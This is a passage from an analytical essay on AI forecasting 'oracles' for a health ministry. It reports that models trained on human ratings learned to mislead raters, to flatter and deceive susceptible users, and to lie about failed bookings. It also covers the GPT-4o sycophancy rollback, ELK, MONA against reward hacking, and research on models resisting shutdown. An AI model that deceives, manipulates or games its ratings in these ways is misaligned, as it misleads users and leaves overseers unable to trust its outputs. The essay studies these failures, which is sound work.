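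The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used one reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and another built from the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how students check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
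|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more correct. With the task-specific reward, readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers, where it used to contradict itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that students thought to write.

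These models were small, and the time limits were tight. A ministry could give its raters a week for each forecast, but it would then collect far fewer ratings. A detection method that looks inside the network had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models, whose developers had not intended them to mislead anyone.

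### Two reporters with the same marks

Even if raters never made a mistake, a problem would remain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by using a predictor to search for sequences of actions after which the security camera should show the diamond in place. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must in some sense represent the swap to predict the footage correctly, but the people watching the predicted footage see a diamond and approve.

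Developers would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there, so they add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has calculated into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the same footage.

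The ministry could face the same problem. Suppose a plan makes patients pay for influenza tests. Fewer people get tested, so recorded cases fall while infections stay the same. An oracle that forecasts the records well has to account for the drop in testing. If officials ask whether fewer people will fall ill, a direct translator answers no, but a human simulator answers yes because officials looking at the records would think so.

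If officials answer all 10,000 training questions correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both get full marks. If the officials get 100 wrong, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still gets full marks, while the direct translator answers honestly and loses marks on those 100. Careful labelling removes that disadvantage but doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

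Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. The person who planned the tampering could label the data, since they know things that observers miss. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning people are capable of. AI assistants could improve people's understanding, but a predictor might still use facts that people don't understand. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator tends to give the same reassuring answer. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked on the problem, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state to pick randomly among the situations that people would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being any more honest.

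Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. So their argument shows that good ratings can't guarantee honesty, but not that training usually produces human simulators. They thought a direct translator might well emerge, since the predictor has already done most of the computation. Which reporter training produces depends on which is easier to learn, and we can't tell that from the ratings. Bengio and colleagues hope that their predictor will learn what is true rather than what people say, which is similarly uncertain.

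### Learning whom to flatter

A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With the minister, though, the oracle can often infer from a question who is asking and what they hope to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on ratings from its own users.

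The researchers used a small, safety-trained language model as the chatbot and had other language models play the users. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

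The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 1 and honest advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 0.98 |
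| Encourage only susceptible users | 1.00 |

Targeting susceptible users earns the highest average rating, but only by 0.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect it either, since the trained model scored the same on those tests as the original when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which made the model look better on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York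 in such weather.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and they admit that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The result about minorities makes this less of a problem, because it would apply even if only a few real people rated answers as the susceptible users did. An oracle shared by fifty health ministries could learn to flatter the one minister who rewards flattery and still give honest forecasts to the others.

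### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI encountered a milder version of this with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had already said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This diagnosis was early, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other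 changes.

The checks before release failed because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the measurements look good.

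### People prefer the advice that misleads them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that users rated flattering answers more highly. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

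In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those the AI endorsed rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

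The study compared endorsement with criticism because the researchers found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The figures therefore don't measure how far flattery moves people from where they would have been with no advice. People did rate the flattering adviser higher, even though it was the worse one. A minister who likes a reassuring forecast and comes back for more is giving developers the signals they use to judge success.

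Newer measurements indicate when this behaviour appears in training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers and learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that ratings alone cause the behaviour. It is also weak evidence about companies' closed models.

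Giving way to an objection isn't always sycophantic, since the objector may know something. Suppose the oracle is 90 per cent sure of an answer, and the minister objects to 60 per cent of wrong answers but only 20 per cent of right ones. An objection then triples the odds that the answer is wrong, so the oracle's confidence should fall to 75 per cent and it should keep its answer. If it had been only 60 per cent sure, its confidence should fall to 33 per cent, and it should change its mind. Whether the oracle should give way therefore depends on how sure it was before the objection. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

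Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it and criticizes the research for not examining how people perceive the answers. Cheng and colleagues have since studied this for personal advice, though not for ministers reading forecasts, and found that people often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

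### Waiting for the results

The obvious remedy is to ignore ratings and score each answer once the truth is known. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. When they trained models on actual rather than apparent correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

But the models' answers could not change the passage or whether a program worked, whereas a forecast for the ministry can change the season it describes. Scoring that forecast by results therefore brings back the incentive to make the season predictable. Scoring only unread answers would avoid this, but operators would have to withhold some of them.

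Plans that the ministry turns down also never produce results. If developers use the minister's ratings instead, the minister's opinion becomes the only feedback on those plans.

### Judging each answer before its effects

Developers could keep using ratings without rewarding an answer for what happens afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which training adjusts each step only for the reward given to that step, but the overseer who gives the reward considers whether the step looks likely to turn out well. A system can then learn to give advice whose benefits come months later, provided that its overseer can foresee them.

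Suppose the oracle advises the ministry on Monday about how to monitor the epidemic, and the minister rates its new forecast on Friday. If officials have stopped reading hospital reports by then, nobody notices that the forecast is too optimistic, so it gets a better rating.

| Monday's advice | Monday's rating | Friday's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reading the hospital reports | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
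| Rely on the oracle's summaries | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Training that adds up the week's ratings favours the second piece of advice, because that advice makes the minister easier to please later. Under MONA, only Monday's rating counts for Monday's advice, so training favours the first. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on programming tasks, on loan applications and in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a grid of squares. They concluded that it can reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through a series of steps its developers didn't intend.

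MONA doesn't stop an oracle from flattering the minister within a single answer. If the cheerful forecast gets the better rating on Friday, training will still favour it. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to manipulate people even though each conversation consisted of a single reply. MONA would help more in another of their settings, where the chatbot's advice led users to do something harmful that they enjoyed, and they later gave the chatbot higher ratings as a result.

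Developers can also undo the protection when they choose between finished versions. In trials with small groups of users, OpenAI looked at how people used a model as well as how they rated it. If a company trains every version with MONA but releases the one that people return to most often, it selects for effects that build up over weeks, as the outer procedure did in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

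### Influence over events or over operators

An oracle can raise its score by influencing events if developers score its answers by results, or by influencing operators if they score by approval. Combining the two scores doesn't generally cancel the errors. Suppose an encouraging forecast brings in volunteers, so that each 10-point increase in the announced chance of success raises the true chance by 2 points. The results score is 1 minus the squared error. Because the minister likes good news, the mixed score adds a bonus equal to a tenth of the announced probability. With ratings alone, the oracle gets only the bonus.

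| How developers score the oracle | Best-scoring report when 75% would be honest | Best-scoring report when 25% would be honest |
|---|---|---|
| By results | 83% (true chance 77%) | 17% (true chance 23%) |
| By results, with a bonus for optimism | 92% (true chance 78%) | 25% (true chance 25%) |
| By ratings alone | 100% (true chance 80%) | 100% (true chance 40%) |

Both incentives push up the forecast for the promising plan, and the mixed score makes that forecast worse than scoring by results alone would. For the unpromising plan, the incentives push in opposite directions and happen to cancel out, so a developer who tested the mixed score only on unpromising plans would conclude that it works perfectly.

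Feedback distorts the forecast most when it consists of ratings alone, because nothing stops the forecast from rising. A real minister would eventually distrust an oracle that always promised certain success, but would probably take longer to notice one that consistently overstated the chance of success by ten points.

Consequence-invariant training avoids both incentives because it ignores all effects of released answers, including their ratings. But ratings also teach a model to write answers that people can follow, so developers would need another way to teach that. They could train a separate model on ratings to put the predictor's figures into words. The minister's approval could then no longer change the number, but it could still reward the second model for making a 60 per cent chance sound certain.

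## What do people mean when they ask for a desirable world?

Even if training doesn't reward an oracle for winning approval, and every probability it reports is correct, somebody still has to decide which probabilities to include. Closing schools for four weeks changes infections, deaths, lessons, wages, traffic and board game sales, and each change causes others in turn. No report can include them all, and requiring accuracy doesn't determine which ones to leave out.

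In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky restated "describe the consequences of an action to the user" as making the user's beliefs about the *relevant* consequences match reality. A consequence is relevant only if the user cares about it, so the task depends on the user's values even though the original wording doesn't mention them. He listed four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody had explained: a grasp of what the user values, a model of the world, a way of finding plans and a way of explaining them. A system that only describes plans doesn't need a way of finding them, but it still needs some grasp of what the user values to explain them well.

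### Two true summaries of one plan

Imagine a severe season in which 200,000 people will catch influenza if schools stay open. The minister asks what closing them would do, and the oracle could print either of these answers:

- Closing schools will prevent 30,000 infections and about 60 deaths, and no hospital will run out of beds.
- Closing schools will cost 4 million pupil-days and postpone 3,000 operations, because nurses will be at home with their children. About 170,000 people will catch influenza anyway.

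A minister who reads the first answer will probably close the schools, and one who reads the second will probably keep them open. Both answers are true, so an oracle scored on the accuracy of each sentence would get a perfect score for either. Printing the largest numbers first doesn't help, because their size depends on the unit. Four million lost pupil-days can also be reported as 200,000 pupils missing 20 days each.

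If the oracle could forecast 1,000 consequences but report only ten, it could write about 2.6 × 10²³ different summaries, all of them true. Choosing among them gives it about 78 bits of freedom, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer. If training has favoured summaries that led to certain decisions, the oracle can steer the ministry with true statements alone.

The ministry can take this choice away by fixing the headings for every report, such as deaths, school days and cost. This helps because anyone can then see and dispute the choice, but the headings cover only what officials thought of. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays described young merchants who worked for years to improve their shopping district. They got better lighting, landscaping and a fountain, but then their landlords raised the rents and they had to leave. If the merchants had written the headings, an oracle could have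 forecast the lighting and the fountain perfectly without mentioning the rent increases.

### Wishes that leave out the obvious

People rarely mention what they take for granted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't enter a burning building to rescue their mother. The owner shows the device a photograph of her and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

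The owner wanted her alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified, but specified only her distance from the building. A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing the building up, so the request sounds much safer than it is. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

That seems too strong for modest wishes. Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out in 10 per cent of possible futures, and an explosion would throw her out in 0.1 per cent. If the owner asks only for her to be outside, the device allows both kinds of future, and she comes out with the firefighters 99 times out of 100. The explosion becomes the usual result only when the owner asks for her to be as far away as possible, because firefighters stop at the street. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies mainly to an oracle that searches for the best plan, and much less to one that describes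 a plan officials wrote.

A minister might ask for the plan that leads to the fewest influenza admissions among people over 80. That plan could be for hospitals to stop admitting people over 80. No official would have thought to exclude it, and a report that covered only admissions would make it look like a success.

### Instructions that can't cover every case

Sometimes the right instruction depends on events that nobody has foreseen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves terms out, even though it seems complete. The buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't think of every such event, and writing terms for all of them would cost too much even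 if they could. Economists therefore treat incomplete contracts as normal, and the paper argues that badly specified rewards are just as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. For example, suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

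A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve this. The boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and then nobody would mind the broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI should be able to find out what the surrounding community would say about the case, instead of relying on a fixed list of the community's values. They present this as a research programme, not a finished method.

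People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or let a judge decide when more is known. An oracle lets a ministry leave decisions until later in the same way. Suppose the standing rule is to close schools whenever that would prevent 20,000 infections, and this year the closure would fall during final examinations. An agent following the rule would close the schools, while a minister advised by an oracle could make an exception, but only if the oracle reports that the closure would overlap with the examinations.

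Rewarding what is easy to measure can make such omissions worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because teachers paid by scores put less effort into creative problem-solving and other things that tests measure badly. Similarly, developers who score an oracle only on infections may get poor forecasts of children's loneliness, even if the forecasts of infections are excellent.

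### Plans that change the people who judge them

Suppose one plan replaces a month of school with lessons at home, and the other is a vaccination drive. The oracle forecasts which plan parents would say they prefer, depending on when the ministry asks them.

| When the ministry asks | Prefer home lessons | Prefer vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 70% |
| A year after home lessons | 65% | 35% |
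| A year after vaccination | 30% | 70% |

Whichever plan the ministry picks, most parents will later say it picked the right one. So an oracle that scores plans by later approval can give a high score to a plan that serves parents well or to one that changes what they want. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in his reply to Karnofsky, in which a system that scores plans by how happy the user ends up would tend to persuade the user to take drugs.

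Scoring plans by today's values removes that incentive, but it treats every change of mind as an error. Parents might come to prefer home lessons because they found that their children learn more that way, or because they lost touch with the school and forgot what it offered. The oracle can forecast the change and even the reasons for it, but these forecasts don't determine whether to judge the plan by the values parents hold today or those they will hold next year.

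### People who disagree

A group may have no single ranking of plans, even if its members' values are fixed. For example, three ministers could accept all the oracle's forecasts but rank the plans differently because they care about different things.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Close schools | Vaccinate | Do nothing |
| Education | Vaccinate | Do nothing | Close schools |
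| Finance | Do nothing | Close schools | Vaccinate |

Two of the three ministers prefer closing schools to vaccinating, two prefer vaccinating to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to closing schools. If they first vote between closing and vaccinating, and then put the winner against doing nothing, they end up doing nothing. If they start with vaccinating against doing nothing, they end up closing the schools. So the question "which plan do the ministers prefer?" has no correct answer, and an oracle that chose the order of the comparisons would also choose the result.

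The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always avoid such trouble and also meet a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the outcome. The ministers could instead give each plan points for how strongly they feel about it, but they would then have to decide whether ten of the finance minister's points count as much as ten of the health minister's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Arrow and the economist Amartya Sen to argue that individual welfare alone can't determine how society should rank its options. People also have to decide together which values to pursue, and any choice will conflict with some people's values.

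### Letting people judge described outcomes

People often recognise a bad outcome that they would never have thought to forbid. In Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. One reader suggested asking a genie to describe how it will grant the wish, and correcting it if the description includes an explosion. If the description doesn't say what happens to the mother, the person can ask. The reader thought only a malicious genie would give a description inadequate in exactly the way needed to get past these questions.

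This is the most natural way to use an oracle. It needs no theory of value, and it suits a ministry comparing two of its own plans. The main objection is that people judge only the description of an outcome. A search for descriptions that people like can find a misleading one even if no one intends to deceive, much as training an AI on human ratings can teach it to flatter.

Judging plans also takes time. A minister who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 plans needs nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks. An oracle that invents plans would have to predict her verdict on most of them, which requires a model of her values.

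### Predicting what people would endorse on reflection

Under Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would, roughly, work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and had become more like the people they wish they were, and it would act on the wishes that agree. An oracle could use a smaller version of the idea by forecasting how the minister would rank the plans after a year spent studying them with the best critics of each.

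That seems to turn a question of value into a forecast. It also offers a way to handle the parents who change their minds. Their later preference would count if they reached it by learning about home lessons, but not if they had merely forgotten the school.

Nobody can check this forecast, because the minister will never spend that year, just as nobody can check a forecast for a plan that is never carried out. Her conclusion might also depend on whether she heard the doctors or the teachers first. If it did, whoever designed the imaginary year would have chosen the answer. And the three ministers might still disagree after their imaginary years.

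A reader of the essay on wishes gave a reason to want something like this anyway. He feared that writing down present human morality for an AI would preserve its mistakes in exact form, as formalising Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy would have done. But an ideal that corrects unnoticed mistakes may also lead to conclusions that nobody now would accept, and people would have no independent way to tell a correction from an error in the forecast.

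### Learning values from behaviour

An AI could instead infer what people value from what they do. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses systems that learn what to value from labelled examples or by modelling their operators' preferences, and describes open problems with both. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the values that best explain a person's choices. People wouldn't have to put their values into words, and the technique could pick up values they would never think to mention.

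The main objection is that choices reflect beliefs and mistakes as well as values. Suppose the minister can either do nothing or close schools, which would lose 4 million pupil-days, and she closes them. If she believes this prevents 30,000 infections, she must think preventing one infection is worth losing at least 133 pupil-days. If she wrongly believes it prevents 100,000, her choice shows only that she thinks preventing one is worth losing at least 40.

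Suppose her real figure is 80. On the true forecast, closing schools would prevent infections worth 2.4 million pupil-days to her but lose 4 million pupil-days, so she would want the schools open. An oracle that assumed she already knew the true forecast would mistake her error about the forecast for one of her values, and conclude from her past decisions that she wants the schools closed. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because a wrong forecast and a higher figure would both explain every closure. The oracle has to learn separately what she believed, for instance by asking her.

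The level of detail in a model of someone's values matters too. Somebody who likes both dancing and the taste of sugar doesn't want to give up dancing and stay at home eating sugar forever. A system might recommend that if its model adds up momentary pleasures, but not if it models how the person arranges a week. The person may have strong views about which model describes them properly, and those views are among the values the system is supposed to learn.

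### Have language models made the problem easier?

Much of this discussion predates systems that can talk sensibly about ethics. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that such systems should change people's minds. He separated two tasks. The first is to produce a function that people can consult to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI care about the outcomes the function rates highly. Barnett thought that MIRI's researchers had once expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, represented good progress on the first.

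Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 usually gave a reasonable answer when people asked whether an outcome was good, and that it tended to do what they meant. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares had called the story fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

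Barnett's point was that many people around 2015 had feared an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and that language models mostly didn't behave that way. Many readers thought he was claiming either that GPT-4 cared about human values or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. He meant neither, and a year later he wrote that his wording had been careless and restated his point as one about behaviour.

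Yudkowsky replied that understanding had never been the obstacle. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are. This complexity matters for what developers have to get an AI to want, not for what it could predict. A defender of his position explained that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI with a false theory of economics will make bad forecasts, but an AI that doesn't care about people can forecast just as well as one that does.

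A critic answered that training can penalise bad preferences as much as bad forecasts, if half of the training examples penalise behaviour that people dislike. The defender replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal, and then training has nothing to penalise. The same difficulty arises with the direct translator and the human simulator, which receive identical scores.

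They also disagreed about how useful a good judge of outcomes is. One sceptic said a program can already consult human values by dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model can process the whole context and answer at once. The second view seems right for an oracle that describes plans. A model that has learned what people usually care about will probably include the final examinations without being asked, which solves much of the problem of relevance.

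Searching for plans demands much more accuracy than assessing a few that officials propose. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is excellent and the model recognises it, but the model also gives the same rating to one in every 1,000 of the others. If officials show it two ordinary plans, the chance that it wrongly rates either one excellent is about 0.2 per cent. If it searches 10,000 plans, it will rate about eleven excellent, and about ten of those (91 per cent) will be mistakes. Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgement could therefore be adequate for writing reports but far too low for searching for plans.

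Evidence about how models behave has grown since 2023, and it is less encouraging than Barnett's. One early critic asked ChatGPT every week for about a year for a poem that didn't rhyme. Its poems kept rhyming, although it could identify the rhyming words when asked. An older model that hadn't been trained on human ratings wrote unrhymed verse easily. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite a growing body of research in which models deceived people or acted to preserve themselves, including work in which models with incomplete objectives resisted shutdown.

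This supports the reply that understanding what people want isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Barnett, because it doesn't show that the models misunderstood what people wanted. It also affects how far people can rely on a model to judge outcomes, because training has also shaped its answer when it says a plan is good.

Researchers also disagree about how closely an AI's motives must match human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with alien motives is more likely to refuse chances to seize power than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But it calls relying on this extremely dangerous in systems smarter than people, and recommends moving quickly to another arrangement if anyone has to try it.

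### Recording that somebody said torture is wrong

Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI record moral statements, like most other statements, as claims that somebody made. "Torture is wrong" becomes "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", and "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a named person said so.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences can be true. Non-cognitivists hold that a person who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. Everybody can accept that the person said it, so the training data can record the statement without assuming that either view is right. Bengio and colleagues add that even if moral facts exist, the system isn't guaranteed to find them. Their argument for its accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

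A minister who asks whether closing schools is right will therefore get no guaranteed verdict. She can ask how many parents will say it was right, what doctors have written about it, or how she herself would probably answer next year. These are ordinary forecasts, and she still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Many sentences mix fact and value, though. "Closing schools harms children" could mean that reading scores will fall, which the system can forecast. It could also mean that this matters more than the infections prevented, which is a moral claim. Somebody has to separate the two claims before the system can treat them differently. The same issue affects the definition of harm that people write for the guardrail. If officials list deaths but not lost schooling, even an honest predictor will let through an answer that leads a ministry to close its schools for a year.

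## How far can forecasts about plans be checked today?

A ministry that has decided which consequences it cares about still has to find out whether the oracle forecasts them well. People trust weather forecasters because they can compare thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather, but plans rarely produce such a record. A ministry that decides once a winter whether to close schools sees the result of only one option each year. If it closes them in one winter out of five, after 20 years it has four results to judge the closure forecasts against, and it never sees what those winters would have been like with schools open.

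Some results also take decades to appear, such as any effect of a month of school closure on the pupils' adult earnings. And there are few past cases for testing forecasts on the questions where a ministry would most want help, such as how people would behave in a new kind of pandemic.

The little evidence there is suggests that skill at forecasting ordinary questions does not carry over to plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which compares human and AI forecasters, tried conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI expected gradual improvement and still rated AI below the best humans on such questions. They are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the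 outcomes.

Forecasters have also done badly on questions without precedent. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this as one of many underestimates of AI progress over several years. Some experts reply that these misses are correlated and amount to one mistake, which a good forecaster might make.

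### The record on ordinary questions

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI systems and human forecasters. When the institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, still led every AI system on it. By July 2026 that lead had probably gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with figures of 14 to 16 per cent. These results are consistent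 with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, has an interest in the result. It objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that this adjustment is an extrapolation, and that developers now know what kinds of questions to expect. A superforecaster quoted in the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will pass the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

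Humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake its selected professional forecasters until mid-2027, though the Cup doesn't directly compare AI with those professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

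AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting whether a given event will happen by a given date. That is useful to a ministry, but predicting what would happen if the ministry took some action is a different skill.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Randomised trials provide a better test, because researchers carry out a plan for one randomly chosen group and not for another. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the documents that economists had filed before running their studies, and asked the models to forecast the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that first appeared after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

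For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error 0.098. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be 0.8 and 1.5 points. Many of the true effects were also small, so it matters how well a cruder method would have done.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all questions | Mean squared error without sampling noise |
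|---|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

A trial's published result differs from the true effect by chance, and no forecaster could predict that difference. The right-hand column shows squared error after subtracting the part due to chance, for the 538 questions where Vivalt could estimate it. On those questions, Astra's remaining error was 62 per cent lower than that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect.

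The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models tested, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors. A minister could therefore get some warning of which forecasts to distrust.

This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can forecast the effects of plans, but it has gaps. No human experts forecast the same questions. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from 39 papers, and only 1,459 remained after matching and screening, mostly because the papers didn't report a result that fitted the question. Studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Nearly all the papers reported randomised trials, although two studied policy changes (school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits). A trial in 50 schools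 can't measure what happens when a ministry closes every school at once and nurses across the country stay at home with their children. Researchers had also thought all these interventions worth trying, whereas an oracle that searches 10,000 plans may return one unlike anything anyone has tried.

Choosing between plans is a slightly different task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a test of forecasting which of two AI research ideas had worked better. The AI system was right about 29 of 45 pairs (64.4 per cent), while the majority vote of five experts was right about 22 (48.9 per cent). With only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent.

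### Answers that contradict each other

Some checks need no outcome at all. Suppose a ministry puts four questions to an oracle separately and gets these answers:

- The ministry will close schools this winter: 30 per cent.
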